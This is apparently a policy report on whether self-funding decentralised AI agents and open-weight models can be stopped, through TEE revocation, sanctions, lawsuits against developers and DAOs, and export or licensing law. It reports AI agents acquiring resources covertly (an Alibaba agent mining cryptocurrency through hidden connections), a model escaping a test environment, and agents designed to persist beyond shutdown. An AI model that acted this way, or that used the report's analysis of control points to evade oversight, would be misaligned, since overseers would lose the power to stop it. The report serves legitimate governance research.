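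The chip's manufacturer controls the root keys behind all its certificates. It can revoke a particular processor's certificate, and services that check for revocations will then reject that machine. The program keeps running there but can no longer prove to those services what it is. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies, so the US government could try to order any of them to revoke a certificate. It would first have to find out which machines the agent was using, because revoking a whole line of processors would also affect banks, hospitals and every other customer using them. A stolen root key would be a more serious threat, because the thief could certify a fake TEE and use it to request the agent's keys from the key service.

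Manufacturers also issue firmware updates to fix security flaws. A machine without the latest update may fail attestation, and installing the update usually requires a restart. The processor accepts only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, so the agent's safety depends on the manufacturer never signing a version that weakens the TEE.

In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on TEEs: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each uses a small device placed between the processor and its memory. The Battering RAM device cost about $50, and the equipment for each of the other two cost less than $1,000. WireTap extracted the attestation key from an Intel server and showed that this endangered several blockchain networks, including Phala, a market for computing in TEEs. TEE.fail extended the method to newer memory and to Intel's and AMD's current TEEs, and used the stolen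 keys to undermine Nvidia's attestation as well. Intel and AMD replied that they don't design TEEs to withstand someone with physical access to the machine.

A large cloud company guards its buildings and vets its staff, which makes a physical attack on its machines difficult. On an open computing market, the machine's owner may be a stranger with the tools and time to carry one out. Decentralised agents therefore use trusted execution environments (TEEs) in the setting where TEEs are weakest. Police who seized a machine while it was running might also be able to extract the agent's keys and take its money.

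### Spore.fun

The most ambitious attempt to create self-funding agents is Spore.fun, which a team at Phala launched on 25 December 2024. In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed it for about four months. They collected 17,232 posts by the original agent, traced payments on the Solana blockchain and held two interviews with core developers.

Each agent ran in a TEE on Phala's network, with a memory of its past exchanges and a set of adjustable settings that served as its genes. When it started, it launched a meme coin, a token that people buy mainly in the hope of selling it for more. The agent promoted the coin on X and paid for its computing from the proceeds. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the agent could create offspring with slightly altered settings. An agent that did not reach this target within a set period, such as 14 days, had instructions to destroy itself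 and send any remaining money to a common treasury.

The original agent had 13 descendants: two in the second generation, six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By 18 May 2025 all 13 had stopped. The original was still running. Its coin was worth $1.1 million in total, and its wallet held $114,072.

Hu and Rong describe the pressures on the agents but do not say why each one died. Trading bots watched the wallets that funded new launches and bought up the first coins within the same block, which left little for ordinary buyers. This wiped out the first batch of offspring, and the developers changed the launch procedure twice to protect later ones. The market for meme coins also slumped. The agents' only income came from speculators, so they had no other source of funds when the speculators left.

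Other writers present Spore.fun as proof that agents can be unstoppable. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) describes Spore.fun's agents as having "no human able to reach in and stop them". Hu and Rong write in their 2026 paper that even the original developers cannot terminate an agent once it is running, but they reported in 2025 that the developers had a "kill switch" and could use it on any agent at will. The 2025 study is better evidence because it draws on interviews with those developers. The 2026 paper may conflate taking an agent's keys with ending its program, since a TEE can stop developers from doing the first without stopping them from doing the second.

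Even without the kill switch, the agents depended on a single computing network, whose team had also created the experiment. The agents also needed the social network X to attract buyers. X limits accounts to 2,400 posts a day, requires a verified phone number from anyone who posts through its programming interface, and can suspend accounts it considers inauthentic. Hu and Rong call the agents' sovereignty "provisional" for reasons like these. By the standard set out at the start, Spore.fun had several points of control, and its developers had to step in repeatedly to keep new agents running.

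### Whether an agent can earn its keep

An agent needs a model it can run or rent, access to its keys and memory, a host willing to take its money, and enough money. Qu and colleagues express the last condition as

E[R] ≥ C_inference + C_tools + C_cloud + C_transactions + C_retries

where E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period. The costs on the right are for running the model, using outside tools, renting machines and storage, paying blockchain fees, and repeating work that failed.

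One agent reportedly wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At the earlier price of $0.56 an hour per card, that would rent two gaming graphics cards around the clock. The sixteen needed for Kimi-K2.5 would cost about $1,500 a week. The agent's income could just about have covered the cost of running a small model, provided that readers and advertisers kept paying for its posts.

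Qu and colleagues list four barriers. Agents often fail at realistic paid work. No good benchmark measures an agent's earnings and costs together. Small errors early in a long task can spoil everything that follows. An agent that modifies itself may break abilities it already had.

Their evidence for the first barrier is out of date. They cite a success rate of 2.5 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects. By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). But Fable is a closed model, so Anthropic could stop an agent that relied on it by closing the agent's account. An agent independent of every AI company would have to use a somewhat weaker open-weight model.

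Better models may not make agents rich, because everyone else can use the same models. *on the loose* expects competition to push the price of online piecework down until it barely covers an agent's computing costs. A company running the same model legally could also get cheaper machines and sign contracts in its own name. The essay therefore expects many self-sovereign agents to turn to crime, where margins are sometimes higher. That is plausible, but crime gives the authorities a much stronger reason to look for the machines the agents run on.

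An agent that runs at a loss can still last a long time on savings. If it has a balance *B*, costs *C* a month and revenue *R* a month, and *R* is less than *C*, it runs out of money after

T = B / (C − R)

months. Suppose that the original Spore.fun agent could spend its whole $114,072 and never earned another cent. That would rent one gaming card for about 23 years, or the sixteen cards for Kimi-K2.5 for about 17 months. An opponent waiting for a well-funded agent to go bankrupt could wait a very long time, unless its savings were in a meme coin that collapsed.

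### Copies that outrun removal

Qu and colleagues say that a family of agents can persist when it creates copies faster than others remove them. This condition is necessary for long-term survival but does not guarantee it, because a small family can die out by chance. If each copy creates others at an average rate *λ* and disappears at a lower average rate *μ*, all independently, a family of *n* copies dies out with probability

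(μ/λ)ⁿ

Suppose that, on average, each copy creates a new one every 20 days and lasts 30 days. The ratio of these times is two thirds, so a family that starts with one agent still has a two-in-three chance of dying out. If it starts with ten agents, the chance falls to about 1.7 per cent.

The assumption that copies fail independently is again doubtful. Copies that share a wallet, a hosting company or a way of earning money can all fail together, as most of Spore.fun's descendants may have done. New copies may also compete with the old ones for the same work, so that their combined costs grow faster than their combined income.

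Qu and colleagues expect that the first such agents will share a wallet with their developer or pass on part of their profits, because developers want to make money. A developer who shares the wallet can halt the agents by withdrawing the funds, and a court with power over the developer can order the withdrawal. Some people would rather not have this control. *on the loose* reports that its author has met several, some of them wealthy, who intend to release self-sovereign agents.

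Qu and colleagues conclude that centralised control will affect how common these agents are, but not whether they exist. In this report's terms, they expect suppression to work and erasure to fail. They also argue that a few such agents could do a lot of damage, as a few early computer viruses did.

### What bankruptcy does, and who inherits

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* argues that an agent on a blockchain can go bankrupt but cannot die. It freezes when its wallet doesn't hold enough to pay for the next transaction, and anyone can revive it decades later by adding money. This is roughly true of a smart contract, but much less so of an agent with a large model. When the agent stops paying rent for its server, the hosting company gives the machine to another customer and usually deletes the disk. Reviving the agent then requires saved copies of its weights, memory and keys, and someone willing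 to restart it.

The same paper describes a hypothetical Ethereum standard from 2035 that would require every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. The heir could claim the agent once several independent witnesses had confirmed the owner's death. If the heir did not come forward, a community vote would choose a new owner. The paper also lists weaknesses in this proposal. Thieves could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead, and an automatic transfer on death would give the heir a motive for murder. An agent could also hire people to pass the identity checks and create a false human heir, which would in effect let it inherit itself.

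*on the loose* proposes permanent identifiers for all agents, including those without an owner. Businesses could then refuse to deal with an agent known to have committed crimes, and authorities could freeze its assets. The essay opposes an outright ban on ownerless agents because crime would then be their only way to earn money. Both proposals rely on hosting companies, exchanges and shops to check identities, since an agent that breaks the law has no reason to register honestly.

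### Payments that nobody can reverse

Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that agents with cryptocurrency create new kinds of harm, which they label autonomy, anonymity and automaticity. A blockchain has no equivalent of a bank that can freeze accounts and reverse payments. Its accounts don't carry real names, and its contracts let strangers deal with each other without trust by guaranteeing payment. In their main example, an owner tells an agent to increase its holdings however it sees fit, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The contract could keep taking victims' money even after the authorities found and stopped the agent.

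The reported incidents are less sinister. An agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker tricked another agent, AIxbt, into sending about $100,000 of ether. An agent in development at Alibaba began mining cryptocurrency through hidden network connections without being told to. The Alibaba case supports the worry about agents acquiring resources for themselves. The first two mainly show how easily agents lose money, which makes long-term independence less likely.

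Marino and Juels somewhat overstate how hard cryptocurrency is to control when they write that accounts generally cannot be frozen. They acknowledge elsewhere that stablecoin issuers can freeze them, and that exchanges can check customers' identities. Their remedies include testing models' blockchain skills before release, adapting fraud-detection systems to spot agents, and building kill switches into the contracts that agents create.

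The people who build these agents have mixed feelings about kill switches. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed founders, developers and other experts for *Trustless Autonomy* and found that interest in such agents comes from a desire for privacy, community ownership and freedom from censorship, even though the underlying models still make mistakes. Sealing a model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) protects it from dishonest people, but also prevents well-meaning people from correcting it. Hu and colleagues recommend flexible fail-safes. Any fail-safe gives somebody the power to intervene, so a developer who adds one can no longer fully claim that nobody can stop the agent.

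### Last-resort measures

If an agent spread worldwide and threatened large numbers of people, governments might consider measures that affect whole countries. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines three such measures that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

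The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth to send out electromagnetic pulses strong enough to damage electronics. Nobody knows how well this would work. A windowless building with metal walls cuts the strength of the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may be well shielded. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. The pulses could also cripple the power and communications that people would need to fight the AI, while leaving the AI working.

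Shutting down the internet would mean disabling the systems that direct its traffic or physically disconnecting its main junctions. The first approach might work for a time, but it would require control over many organisations at once, many of them outside the United States. Nine of the 12 organisations that run the root servers of the domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses, are American. Most address lookups would probably fail about a day after those servers closed, but a capable AI could avoid the problem by using numerical addresses directly. Physical disconnection would be even harder because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 existing or planned undersea cables. Either approach would badly disrupt hospitals, banks and other essential services, and would contain the AI without deleting it.

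The remaining option is to release specialised AI tools that compete with the rogue AI for computing power, or find and delete its copies. Vermeer considers this more targeted but speculative, since the tools might fail against a sophisticated opponent or get out of control themselves.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three measures is likely to be reliable, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. The paper deliberately assumes an extreme case, an AI that can keep running without people to maintain its machines, whereas Spore.fun's agents could not survive a bad market for meme coins. Authorities dealing with an agent that rents GPUs would do better to start with the local measures Vermeer sets aside, such as cutting power to a particular data centre.

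Local measures work only if investigators know which machines to target. In *Infinite Potential*, a 2025 RAND exercise, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They identified establishing who or what was responsible as one of their main needs, because the international response depended on it.

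## Legal action against developers, DAOs and contracts

A government that can't find the machines running a service can still take legal action against the people who wrote it, govern it or profit from it. The closest tested precedent for a decentralised AI service is Tornado Cash, where the authorities sanctioned the contracts and sought to imprison the developers.

### How Tornado Cash works

Anyone can follow money from account to account on Ethereum. Tornado Cash makes this harder by mixing equal deposits. A user sends 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 ether to the pool for that amount, along with the hash of a secret number. Later the user gives the pool's contract a zero-knowledge proof that they know the secret behind one of the deposits, without revealing which one. The contract then pays the same amount to a new account. If a thousand people have each made one deposit, an observer has a one in a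 thousand chance of picking the right one. Each user's privacy therefore depends on how many others use the pool.

The new account has no ether to pay for gas, and sending it some would reveal the link. Third parties called relayers solve this by submitting the withdrawal, paying the gas and keeping a small fee. They never hold the user's money, and using them is optional.

Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov were among the developers who launched Tornado Cash in 2019. In 2020 they gave up their power to change its pools in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. The Tornado Cash DAO controls other parts, such as the register of relayers, but cannot alter the pools.

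### Sanctions on a contract that nobody owns

On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, put Tornado Cash on its list of blocked persons. OFAC alleged that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had laundered more than $7 billion through Tornado Cash. The order covered the project's website, 37 contracts and a donation address, and prohibited Americans from dealing with any of them.

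Six users sued over the sanctions. They lost in a Texas district court in August 2023 but won in November 2024, when the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled in *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024) that OFAC had exceeded its powers. The statute behind the sanctions lets the president block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. The judges reasoned that property must be something a person can own and keep others out of, and nobody can keep anyone out of the pools. White, who writes about the cryptocurrency industry, quotes the court's observation that even the North Korean hackers could withdraw their money despite the sanctions.

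The Treasury's regulations define property broadly, to include contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever". But the court found that people could own or hold rights in everything the regulations list, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. It also held that an immutable smart contract is neither a contract nor a service in the legal sense, as BakerHostetler's *Victory for Tornado Cash as Court Rules Sanctions Were Unlawful* (2024) explains.

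The ruling covers only Tornado Cash's immutable contracts because the plaintiffs did not sue over the ones that somebody could change, as Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024) points out. The judges' reasoning also gives no protection to a contract whose owner can pause it or replace its code, so the contracts that are easiest to stop technically are also the easiest to sanction. The judges invited Congress to update the statute, which dates from the 1970s.

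On 21 March 2025 the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list, including the parts the ruling had not protected. A month later the Texas court barred the Treasury from enforcing the original order.

### The developers' trials

Dutch police arrested Pertsev two days after the sanctions began. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted him of laundering $1.2 billion and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. According to Blockworks' *Alexey Pertsev found guilty of money laundering, faces 64 months in prison*, the judges found that he had "consciously accepted the significant chance" that the deposits included the proceeds of crime.

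Pertsev's lawyer, Judith de Boer, argues that this treats a neutral tool as the criminal. She also asks whether a developer who cannot change the code should be responsible forever for what strangers do with it. That is a reasonable objection to holding developers liable for every future user's actions. It is less persuasive for the period when Pertsev was still working on the project, and the Dutch court took the view that Tornado Cash worked exactly as its developers had designed it. Pertsev left detention in early 2025 to prepare his appeal. *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026), by the DeFi Education Fund, which supports him, reports that the appeal court had not set a hearing date and that a moderator at a conference on the case hoped for one in 2027.

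Storm stood trial in New York in the summer of 2025. His lawyers argued that making a tool with both lawful and unlawful uses is not itself a crime, and that the developers had tried to block some users. After nearly a week, the jury convicted him on one of three charges, conspiracy to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, according to Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025). That charge carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on the other two, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to break sanctions, so prosecutors could try him again on those charges.

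Later that month a senior Justice Department official said the department would not approve new charges of the first kind against developers of truly decentralised software who never hold customers' money. This policy did not change the law, and a later administration could reverse it.

Authorities have found it easier to act against mixers that somebody operates. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran the mixer Bitcoin Fog. Bitcoin Fog took customers' coins into its own accounts. Samourai Wallet, another mixer, let customers keep control of their coins but needed a central server to match customers with each other. American authorities seized its servers in April 2024, and the mixing stopped. A GPU network whose gateway assigns all the jobs resembles Samourai Wallet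 more than Tornado Cash.

### How far use fell

Tornado Cash's pools kept working throughout the sanctions and the trials, but people used them far less. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared the pools' average weekly activity on Ethereum before and after the sanctions, using data up to December 2023. Deposits fell from about 1,184 a week to 307, and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341, a combined drop of about 72 per cent.

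Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, give a larger figure. They studied Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon up to June 2025 and found that activity on all three fell by more than 90 per cent within a month. The paper's abstract mentions a limited recovery after the sanctions ended, but its detailed results show none.

The 72 per cent figure is probably the better estimate for Ethereum. Cristodaro and colleagues write that the pools there averaged more than 3,800 deposits a week before the sanctions, which would be about 200,000 a year. But they count only 201,751 deposits in total, over more than five years. The 3,800 average therefore seems to come from a busy period, which makes the fall look steeper.

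The two studies also disagree about how much money stayed in the pools. Cristodaro and colleagues report that the Ethereum pools, which had held more than 200,000 ether, lost over two thirds of it within 18 months and kept shrinking. But subtracting the withdrawals in their table from the deposits leaves about 148,000 ether in June 2025, or $444 million at the $3,000 per ether assumed earlier, so some people evidently still trusted the contracts with a lot of money. That balance fits better with the Federal Reserve study, which found that users took money out at first and later put much of it back. Three of the four pools held more on average after the sanctions than before, and the 100-ether pool held less.

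Both studies attribute much of the fall in use to intermediaries. The main websites went offline, some exchanges blocked transactions involving the sanctioned addresses, and large wallets disabled access or displayed warnings. Cristodaro and colleagues add that respected developers publicly distanced themselves from the project, which may have put off newcomers more than any technical block. Activity on BNB Smart Chain and Polygon fell too, although those networks relied less on American companies. This may be because the same wallets serve all three chains.

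This is good evidence of suppression, but it can't show how much each cause contributed. Neither study compares Tornado Cash with a similar mixer that was not sanctioned, so some of the decline may come from users' fear of the law or from that year's slump in cryptocurrency markets. Cristodaro and colleagues also leave out copies of Tornado Cash and acknowledge that people may have moved to services the researchers could not observe. Marino and Juels list some ways around such controls, including exchanges in countries that don't enforce identity checks.

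An AI service might lose fewer users than Tornado Cash did. A mixer gives each user less privacy as others leave, which encourages more people to leave, whereas a model answers equally well however many people use it. However, an AI service that loses most of its customers may no longer earn enough to keep its GPUs running, while Tornado Cash's contracts need no GPUs and can sit almost idle for years at no cost.

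### When DAO members are liable

American courts have so far been unsympathetic to some DAO founders' hope that a group without a company, an office or a director would leave nobody to sue. Under the law of California and most other states, two or more people who run a business together for profit form a general partnership, even if they never meant to. Each partner can be liable for all of the partnership's debts. If a court awards $1 million against a partnership of ten people, the claimant can collect the whole sum from the richest partner, who then has to pursue the other nine for their shares.

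The first major case concerned bZx, a set of contracts for trading with borrowed money. In 2021 its founders transferred control from their company to a DAO, later called Ooki DAO, and told supporters this would help protect the project from regulators. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) fined the company and its two founders $250,000 for running an illegal trading service, and sued the DAO for continuing it.

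The CFTC served Ooki DAO by posting the court papers in the help chat on the DAO's website and on its online forum. A federal judge in San Francisco ordered the agency to serve the founders too, because they held tokens, and then accepted that the DAO was an unincorporated association that could be sued. Nobody appeared in court to defend it. In June 2023 the judge ordered the DAO to pay $643,542, banned it from trading and told it to shut down its website.

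The CFTC defined the association as the token holders who had voted. One of its commissioners, Summer Mersinger, dissented, arguing that this would discourage people from voting. That is a serious problem if a DAO controls a dangerous model, because turnout is already very low in most DAOs and making voters liable could leave too few to pass a vote to pause the model.

The Ooki judgment was against the DAO as a group, so the court did not decide whether individual voters had to pay. Two other rulings came closer to deciding that question. In one, in March 2023, a court in San Diego let bZx customers who had lost money in a $55 million theft pursue a claim that bZx's token holders were general partners.

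In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, Andrew Samuels sued over money he lost on tokens issued by Lido, a service that helps people earn rewards from Ethereum's validators. Lido argued that it was software, not a legal entity. In November 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that Samuels had plausibly described Lido as a general partnership. The judge kept three venture capital firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, in the case because Samuels alleged that they had taken part in running Lido, but dismissed a fourth, Robot Ventures, because the allegations about its role were insufficient.

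Both rulings came early in the cases, when judges assume the plaintiff's factual claims are true. They don't establish that every token holder is a partner. The Lido ruling suggests that active participation matters, which puts large delegates and investors at much greater risk than someone who bought a few tokens and did nothing more.

### What a legal wrapper changes

A DAO can reduce its members' risk by registering as a legal entity, which lawyers call a wrapper. In 2021 Wyoming began letting DAOs register as limited liability companies. The company owes its own debts, so members normally risk only what they invested. They can still be liable for wrongs they commit themselves.

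In return, the DAO must have a registered agent in Wyoming to receive court papers and publish the address of the contracts that manage it. As enacted, the law also dissolves a DAO that goes a year without approving a proposal or taking any action. More than half of the DAOs that Madhwal and colleagues measured had gone a year without completing a vote, so this rule could affect quite a few.

Wyoming added a second option in 2024, the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association, for groups of at least 100 members. The association can run a business and pay people for their work, but it can't distribute profits to members. Uniswap's DAO chose this form in 2025.

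A legal wrapper protects a DAO's members but makes its service easier to stop. Wyoming's 2021 law requires that the DAO's contracts can be updated. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that developers who use proxies to meet such a requirement may bring their contracts back within OFAC's reach, since the *Van Loon* ruling protects only code that nobody can change. Founders therefore have to choose between protecting themselves and protecting the contract. A registered DAO with upgradeable contracts has an agent who can receive an order, a treasury it could lose and the technical ability to comply.

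### A DAO that pays for a model

Suppose a DAO with no legal wrapper votes to pay GPU owners to run an open-weight model. Customers pay through a smart contract that nobody can change. The DAO tops up these fees from a treasury controlled by nine people, any five of whom can move the money. A small company runs the website, and a venture capital fund holds a tenth of the tokens and votes regularly. Fraudsters then use the model to steal from thousands of people, and both a regulator and the victims go to court.

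The company, the fund and the nine keyholders are the obvious defendants, because plaintiffs can probably identify them and they have made decisions about the service. Under the reasoning in the Ooki and Lido cases, plaintiffs could also sue the DAO and name its most active voters as partners. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that the DAO broke a particular law or a duty to the victims, which might be harder than finding someone to sue. GPU owners could also be defendants if they knew what the machines were doing, but people who only hold tokens would be poor targets.

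A court could order the company to take down the website, and the keyholders to stop the payments and hand over the treasury. It could order the fund to vote to close the service. It could also award damages, which may frighten members more than an order to stop. The cards that hold one copy of Kimi-K2.5 cost $6,500 a month at the price given earlier, so a DAO that ran twenty copies would spend $130,000 a month. If customers' fees covered only half of that, the DAO could still pay for ten copies after a court froze its treasury.

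A court order can't make the keyholders change a contract they have no power to change, and American courts generally accept that a person can't be in contempt for failing to do the impossible. But several have rejected this excuse from people who made compliance impossible themselves, so a founder who gave up control after hearing that a lawsuit was coming would risk being held in contempt. Even a founder who stayed out of jail might have to pay damages for releasing the contract.

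Sanctions would work in a similar way. Under *Van Loon*, the US Treasury could not block the payment contract, but people own the website's domain name, the project's treasury and the GPUs, and the US Treasury could block those if a foreign person had an interest in them. The service would then lose its public web address, its subsidy and some of its machines.

An anonymous group based in several countries would be harder to sue, and some of its members might ignore an American judgment. The service would then depend on people willing to stay anonymous and avoid large exchanges for years.

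### Hu and Rong's case for rules built into protocols

Hu and Rong use Tornado Cash to argue that ordinary law can't govern this kind of system. Laws, licences and fines work by directing a person's behaviour. The authorities must be able to identify that person, observe their conduct and exercise power over them, and the person's obedience must change what the system does. An anonymous developer can't be identified, which creates the accountability gap. Pertsev's obedience would change nothing, because sending him to prison could not stop the contracts, and this is the incapacitation gap. They think either gap is enough to make this form of regulation fail.

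Hu and Rong draw on the philosopher John Searle's distinction between rules that regulate an existing activity and rules that make an activity possible. A speed limit regulates driving, and a driver can break it. The rules of chess define what counts as a move, so a player who ignores them is no longer playing chess. Hu and Rong want the protocols that AI agents use to have rules of the second kind, so that a forbidden transaction fails instead of leading to a fine.

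Their examples are two draft Ethereum standards, ERC-8004 and ERC-8183. ERC-8004 is meant to narrow the accountability gap with public registers of agents' identities, reputations and checked work. An unregistered agent can't be found or build a reputation through them. ERC-8183 is aimed at the incapacitation gap. A customer locks a payment in a contract, an agent does the job, and the contract releases the money only if an evaluator approves the result. An optional check can block funding for a job if the agent's reputation is too low.

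Hu and Rong are right that neither the sanctions nor the prison sentence stopped the contracts. But the sanctions were addressed to people, and use of Tornado Cash fell sharply partly because many of them obeyed. Website hosts, exchanges and users could all respond to the law even though the developers no longer controlled the pools. Hu and Rong's claim that the incapacitation gap makes deterrence ineffective is therefore too strong, since it assumes that a system's creator is the only person the law can usefully target.

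They partly concede this when they say that decentralised AI is not "ungovernable in any absolute sense", meaning that governments can still influence the people who write the protocols, make the chips and maintain the blockchains. This is a sensible suggestion, but it relies on the same kind of law that they say has failed, because someone has to order the chipmaker to add a restriction and the chipmaker has to obey. They acknowledge that their approach still needs legal institutions, and present it as moving policy "upstream".

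Their proposal is also least effective against the people who most want to avoid it. Both standards are voluntary drafts that few people use. An unregistered agent can still accept a plain transfer of ether, and Hu and Rong admit that agents may move to more permissive chains. The standards could help honest customers avoid bad agents, but a group that wanted to run a banned model would not use them.

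Rules in a protocol also give power to whoever writes them. Hu and Rong therefore set four conditions: the rules need legitimate authority behind them, people must be able to challenge and revise them, their purpose must be clear to non-programmers, and no small group may use them to dominate others. The second condition is hard to meet if nobody can change the contracts. If a protocol wrongly excludes a harmless medical model, somebody needs the power to let it back in, and an authority could order that person to exclude other models.

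A court could also order an ERC-8183 evaluator to stop approving the model's answers. If the service relied on that evaluator alone, the GPU owners would no longer get paid. Customers could get round the order by choosing an evaluator in another country, if the contract allowed it.

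## Legal limits on publishing, hosting and using weights

Lawsuits and sanctions target the people around a service. A government can also try to control the weights themselves by forbidding a developer to publish them, ordering a website to delete them or banning companies from using them. Such control is easiest while one company holds the only copy, and much harder once strangers have downloaded the weights.

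### The export order of June 2026

The government order that led Anthropic to close its two newest models worldwide was an export control. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States.

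It is doubtful that this was an export matter. Users of a hosted model send prompts and get text back, but never receive the weights. The Commerce Department had held for years that letting foreigners use software on an American server does not export the software. Anthropic complied immediately, so the doubt did not delay the shutdown.

The withdrawal was also easy to reverse because Anthropic still had the weights, the servers and the customers. By November the company had released newer versions of both models.

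### Why export controls stop at publication

American export rules generally don't cover technology and software that are already public, such as material in libraries and scientific journals. A January 2025 Commerce Department rule added controls on the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but only if the weights were unpublished. The department announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, days before companies had to start complying with most of it.

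*The open weight paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares this approach to restricting access to a factory while the blueprints are online. The comparison understates the rule's weakness, because published weights are the finished product, which a user can run without building anything.

Because of the exemption, a company could have needed a licence under the 2025 rule to send its weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them to the whole world. Few companies would give away a model worth billions of dollars to avoid applying for a licence, so this loophole matters more to developers who planned to publish anyway.

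The Commerce Department could narrow the exemption for weights, as it long did for encryption software. That would restrict American developers before they published, but it would do little about a model that a Chinese company had already put online or copies that people abroad already had.

Khawam argues that export controls can still work if they are applied at the right points in the supply chain. Chips are the obvious candidate because a government can stop them at the border. Chip controls can delay a model's training and make a large model expensive to run, but they don't stop people from copying or sharing its weights.

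### Bills that would let the government block a model

A licensing system would go further than export controls, because developers would need official permission before releasing a model to anyone. Several American proposals from 2026 would give the government some power to intervene, though not necessarily through a licence.

In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose full name refers to risk oversight, transparency, independent evaluation and reporting. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the act went from a discussion draft to a bill in seven weeks, which is very fast for Congress. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

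The SAFE AI Act was still an outline in late 2026. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published it on 19 November and were asking for comments. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to have safety frameworks and report incidents. It would also create civil penalties and an emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The announcement does not mention licences or open weights.

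Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. According to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), it would let the government block the launch of a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might even make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today.

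Whether the government acts before or after the launch makes little difference for a hosted model but nearly all the difference for an open-weight one. DeepSeek-R1 had 24.8 million recorded downloads in its first 16 months, or about 50,000 a day. If one in ten thousand left a lasting copy, as assumed earlier, downloaders kept about five lasting copies a day. If an agency had issued an emergency order one week after the release, about 35 of these copies would already have existed, and probably more, because interest in a new model tends to be highest at the start.

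A power to block open-weight models therefore depends on testing them before publication, which the US government was apparently not doing in August 2026. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the administration's voluntary safety review seemed to exclude open-weight models. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got out of a test environment and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to release the weights of the next version, 1.2. It would make no sense to exempt that version from review just because more people could run it.

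Testers should examine an open model with its safeguards already removed, since users can remove them, sometimes in minutes, and some will. The result would show what the model can do at its worst, which a government needs to know before an irreversible release. This approach answers the common objection that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also get round the safeguards of closed models, which is true but a weaker answer, because developers of closed models can watch for abuse and close accounts.

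### Are weights speech?

An American rule against publishing weights may have to satisfy the First Amendment, which limits the government's power over speech. If weights are not speech, the government needs little more than a reasonable purpose. If they are, a court will apply one of two stricter tests, depending on how directly the rule targets expression. Intermediate scrutiny requires an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and a rule that restricts no more speech than necessary. Strict scrutiny, for rules that target expression more directly, requires a compelling purpose and a narrowly tailored law.

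The dispute goes back to the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the code for his encryption program, Snuffle, and a paper about it. The State Department refused permission under its export rules. A federal appeals court sided with Bernstein because cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The court later withdrew the opinion and the government settled, so the ruling has no legal force, but other courts adopted its reasoning.

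Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that this reasoning does not extend to weights. People can read source code, whereas even an expert learns almost nothing from reading billions of weights. The main use of weights is to make a computer do something, and in this respect they resemble object code (the ones and zeros that a machine runs), which the Bernstein court expressly did not rule on.

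Weights contain information about how a model works, but any object contains information about how it works. Rozenshtein borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who pointed out that taking a padlock apart is an excellent way to learn how padlocks work. If that made the padlock speech, nearly everything would be speech. Rozenshtein gives a similar answer to people who compare weights to scientific data, saying that researchers can study weights as data but most people use them to run a model.

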